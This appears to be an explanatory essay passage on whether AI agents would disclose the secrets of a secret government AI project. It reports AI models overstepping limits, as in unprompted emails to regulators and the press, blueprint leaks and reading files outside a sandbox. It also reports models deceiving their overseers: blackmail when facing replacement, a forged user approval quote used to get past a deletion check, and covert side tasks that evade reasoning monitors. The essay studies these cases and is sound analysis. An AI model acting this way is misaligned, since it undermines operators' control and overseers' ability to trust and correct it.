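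But AI can take over much of the oversight as well. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Soni reported that the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. Its system reviewed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to a human, according to IT之家. A few people could read 50 transcripts a week, so running agents does not technically require one supervisor for every few of them.

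A project's leaders therefore have some choice about how much human oversight it has. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The leaders of a secret project could do without outside evaluators and accept a greater chance of missing something dangerous.

An accident might undo that reduction in the number of people who know about a project. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and teams had to rebuild their workflows under tighter restrictions. A secret project in the same position might have to bring in security specialists and engineers who hadn't known about it, and they would learn about it just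 when there was something alarming to leak.

### Records of what the AI systems did

AI agents leave unusually detailed records because their prompts, actions and messages can all be logged, whereas two engineers might settle something important in conversation and write nothing down. Anthropic could estimate how much work Claude led only because it had records of thousands of tasks. If something went wrong in a highly automated project, one person with access to the logs might prove it more convincingly than a dozen witnesses could from memory.

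Large collections of records have made big leaks possible before, as in Manning's case. A secret AI project might produce far more text than that in a week, and an AI system could help a leaker find the important parts.

However, somebody has to be able to read the records. If people at Anthropic read only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts its system flags each week, 99.95% go unread. A secret project could let even fewer people search its logs, and record every search they made. It could also delete logs it had no legal duty to keep.

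METR's review of Anthropic shows how much depends on who controls the records. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the redactions existed. A state AI project could classify the conclusions too. The records would then be most useful to an inspector general or a court, provided that someone inside had first given them a reason to look.

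## Whether AI systems could themselves disclose secrets

An AI agent on a secret project may read more of the project's records than any person does, so it could give an inspector general a reason to investigate. It could also send those records to a newspaper, although premise 4 of the argument is the assumption that AI systems will not leak.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to remove a failed safety test from a report to Congress. If the agent doesn't simply comply, it might do one of four things:

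- **Refuse the task.** The manager can edit the report himself or use a more obedient model, and nobody else needs to hear about it.
- **Report inside the organization.** The agent tells an inspector general or a security office.
- **Disclose outside the organization.** The agent emails the original report to a journalist.
- **Disclose by accident.** The agent uploads the report to an outside website to convert the file, or an outsider tricks it into sending a copy.

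The public learns of the failed test only if the information gets out, on purpose or by accident. An AI system's refusal may prevent the misconduct without anyone hearing that a manager attempted it. But if the manager has to ask an employee instead, there is a human witness again.

### Emails to regulators and the press

The best-known case comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In a staged test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. The simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could step in, Claude emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica.

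The instructions for this test told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values". Subtler instructions led to similar but less extreme actions. Anthropic did not publish how often Claude sent emails of this kind, but it searched 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4 and 36 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 therefore disclosed information in at most 14% of those transcripts, and probably in far fewer, because many of the actions may have had nothing to do with disclosure.

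The behavior was unpopular, as the title of VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* suggests, and Anthropic has tried to reduce it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, that later model disclosed less often and needed much more aggressive prompting to do so. The Claude Opus 4.7 system card, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, reports that the remaining cases arose only when the model worked for an organization deliberately concealing serious harm. A state AI project that hid a dangerous accident would fit this description.

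Anthropic still tests for the behavior. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, describes about 4,100 simulated investigations. In each, one AI model probed Mythos and another scored its behavior on several dozen measures, including "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing". The published score is an average over all the investigations, many of which involved no wrongdoing to expose. It is useful for comparing models, but a government couldn't infer from even a very low score how often Mythos would disclose a cover-up it had found.

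Models from different developers vary widely in how often they disclose wrongdoing. Aditya and Gerson asked several models to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, disclosed the problem in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, Kimi's rate fell to zero.

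Kimi's rate also depended on who would receive the email. It was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. Aditya and Gerson concluded that the recipient's financial stake mattered, as well as the ethics of the surveillance. The 29% figure probably overstates the risk that Kimi would approach the press by itself, because the researchers had already addressed the email to the reporter and the model only had to add a warning.

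### Blueprints for a rival company

In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic tested whether 16 models would pass secrets to another company. Each model ran the email system of a fictional military contractor and had access to its defense blueprints. In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, but a new executive was taking the company in a more global direction. Someone claiming to represent a rival company with the same goal as the model then asked it for the blueprints.

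Anthropic ran the test 100 times for each model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent the blueprints in 4% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 57%, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 and two Gemini models in all of them. The emails made clear that the company would not shut the model down and that the model would not gain influence by leaking, so self-preservation doesn't explain the result. Without the conflict of goals, the 16 models leaked only once in total.

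Telling Opus 4 not to disclose confidential information helped only a little. In a harder version, where the company was also about to replace the model, this instruction reduced the leak rate from 96% to 75%. The model's assigned goal mattered much more. In the main version, Opus 4 leaked in only 2% of runs when told to put ethical principles first, but in 84% when told to promote individual autonomy. Managers of a secret project might therefore prevent more leaks by avoiding broad missions for agents than by adding a secrecy rule.

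This was closer to espionage than to a leak as defined here, because the recipient was a rival company rather than the public. The scenario was also contrived. Anthropic closed off the harmless options on purpose and placed the important facts close together, which may have pushed the models towards using them. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

Training seems to have helped since then. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of such scenarios, and the model took deceptive actions in two of them.

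### Why a clean test may not settle the matter

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved more in some tests, though no more than earlier models. In the 2025 study, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

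*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes the company for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Even if its tests were perfectly realistic, a government would need many of them to rule out rare disclosures. Suppose a model went through 4,100 scenarios, as many as in Anthropic's audit, and never disclosed anything. A model with a true disclosure rate of one in 1,400 would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the government couldn't confidently rule out a rate that high. If the project's agents then came across apparent wrongdoing 1,000 times a year, a model with that rate would have a 51% chance of attempting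 at least one disclosure in that time.

A government can test an AI model a million times if it needs to, which it could never do with a human engineer. Copies of a model also behave much alike, so what the government learns about one agent applies to thousands, but a flaw in the model would affect all of them.

An AI agent's attempt to disclose a secret may also fail. The agent at the drug company had an email account that could reach ProPublica, but classified networks are separate from the public internet. An agent on a classified network couldn't carry a disc out of the building, as Manning did, or meet a reporter in person. It might have to go through a person, for example by telling an engineer about an accident that her managers had hidden. That would add one more person who understands the secret and might leak it.

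However, isolation can fail. In one of thousands of trials by an outside tester, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in the testing software to read files outside its permitted environment. The model only brought information in, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a similar flaw might let an agent send information out.

Managers can also read a model's written reasoning, which they can't do with a person. In tests, Anthropic told models to complete an ordinary task, such as scheduling meetings, while secretly completing a harmful one, such as leaking a password-like key. Opus 4 never succeeded unnoticed when a monitoring model could read its reasoning, but it did 19% of the time when its reasoning was hidden. The advantage of being able to read a model's reasoning may be shrinking, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested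 at completing such tasks undetected.

### Accidents and tricks

An AI agent can disclose a secret by accident. The Opus 4.7 system card reports a few cases in which the model risked revealing confidential information this way, most often by sending data through an outside service when one of its usual tools was blocked.

AI agents sometimes get around restrictions to finish a task. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, it found this in fewer than 0.01% of responses, or fewer than 100 per million. In one case the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it supplied a quotation the user had never written. A project that used a similar approval step to control the release of files could lose a secret in the same way, though few workarounds would involve disclosure.

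AI systems could also be tricked into disclosing secrets. In the blueprint test, the models had no proof that the email came from a rival company, and Anthropic compared their response to falling for a phishing attack. A foreign spy might send a similar email, or hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will later read. Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden instructions better than any earlier Claude model on one outside benchmark. An isolated network would also help, since an outsider would first have to get a message onto it.

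Accidental disclosures inside the project may be more common. An agent that works for several teams could answer one team's question with another team's secrets. Anthropic advises organizations to compare what a model can access with what its users need to know. Without this check, a shared assistant could undo the compartments that keep most staff from understanding the whole project.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

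Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells the model to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. It allows that contacting outsiders about severe misconduct could in principle be justified once other options have run out. But Anthropic thinks Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes would be harmful, and that society isn't ready to handle such reports. Claude may object, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened to it.

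Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on refusal than on disclosure. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would partly address Forethought's worry about AI systems loyal only to one leader. But a refusal might stop a plot without exposing it, and the leader could try again with another model.

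OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guide to how its models should behave, is stricter about independent goals. Its 2025 edition forbids models from pursuing goals beyond their instructions and the Spec itself, including enforcing laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI also promises not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or civic participation. This promise overlaps with Anthropic's concern about seizures of power, but it mainly covers what OpenAI will allow.

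Both companies want premise 4 to be true of deliberate leaks. It is less certain whether their models would still refuse to take part in abuses on a secret government project. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. In 2025 it announced models for national security customers, and these models refuse less often when they handle classified material.

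Developers already produce versions of one model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered to the public with strong safeguards and to approved organizations with fewer. During development, Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A government that controlled an AI company, or trained its own model, could keep the rule against disclosing secrets and remove the rule against helping to seize power.

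### Giving AI systems a reporting channel

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes an option between silence and leaking. AI companies would create a channel for reporting misconduct and train the agents they already use for research and monitoring to use it. In the essay's example, an employee secretly gives an outside account access to unreleased models, and the agent sends the evidence through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without alerting the employee.

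Reports would normally go to the company's own reviewers. The essay suggests that an outside channel may be better when misconduct is widespread or involves senior people. It leaves open when an agent should use one, because outside reports could reveal sensitive information. On a state AI project, the obvious recipient would be an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

The essay's main protection against false reports is to have the agent investigate first. In one example, an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files no report. An agent would also have to consider whether it lacks context that only employees have, and whether its questions would tip off a wrongdoer. The essay recommends measuring how reliable the reports are,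 and acting on them as little as possible until that is known.

To investigate a user secretly, an agent may need a workspace that the user can't see, and perhaps hidden reasoning. Because a badly behaved model could use such a space to scheme, the essay proposes giving monitors and the people who review reports access to both.

The biggest obstacle may be the organization. A company has little reason to install a system that could report the company's misconduct, and could quietly sabotage the reporting channel afterwards. The essay therefore suggests that regulation may be necessary. The managers of a secret project would have even more control, since they could change the agents' training, redirect the reports or turn the channel off, and few outsiders could notice. A channel that ran directly to an inspector general would be harder to disable, but only if the inspector general's staff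 could test it themselves.

### The case against disclosure by AI

Anthropic says it doesn't want its models to contact governments or the media about the organizations that use them, because doing so raises privacy concerns and models can't reliably recognize severe wrongdoing from the information they usually have. Wrongdoing would be even harder to recognize in secret government work, which can involve false identities, cover stories and staged attacks that may look like fraud to an agent that sees only part of the record.

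Suppose AI agents handle a million tasks a year, 100 of which involve serious misconduct. If the agents correctly flag 90% of those cases and wrongly flag one in every 1,000 other tasks, they will produce 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. An inspector general's office could work through these reports. If the agents sent them to newspapers instead, they would disclose secrets in about 1,000 cases where there was no serious misconduct.

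A model that leaks on its own judgment would also be open to manipulation. A foreign intelligence service could plant evidence of abuse and wait for the model to expose the project. And if the model's values were subtly wrong, it might act against its operators for bad reasons when they most needed to be able to correct it.

These objections are strong against disclosure outside the organization but much weaker against an internal channel, where a person checks each report before anything happens. Human leakers can also be wrong or manipulated, but the chance that one might talk has given officials a reason to avoid misconduct. Even if the objections are right, replacing people with obedient agents would remove that reason.

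### Agents that report human leakers

The essay's proposed rules list violations of security policies first among their examples of misconduct, and also include theft. A channel built to expose a dishonest manager would therefore also expose an engineer collecting documents for a reporter. In one of the essay's examples, a safety engineer's own monitoring system catches the engineer taking data out of the company.

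This goes further than using language models to search activity logs for suspicious patterns. On a heavily automated project, the engineer would do most of her work through agents. If she asked one to find every record of an accident, her request would reveal what she was looking for, and the agent might prompt her for a reason. She could search by hand, but that might look suspicious when nearly everyone else uses agents.

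An agent could also report an employee who was only preparing a lawful complaint to an inspector general. The 2011 order forbids insider threat programs from seeking out protected disclosures, but an agent can't always tell whether an employee plans a protected disclosure or a leak, and she may not have decided yet. Managers who wanted as few leaks as possible could train agents to report staff but never managers. Such agents would be easier to build than the channel the essay proposes, and managers would have far more reason to want them.
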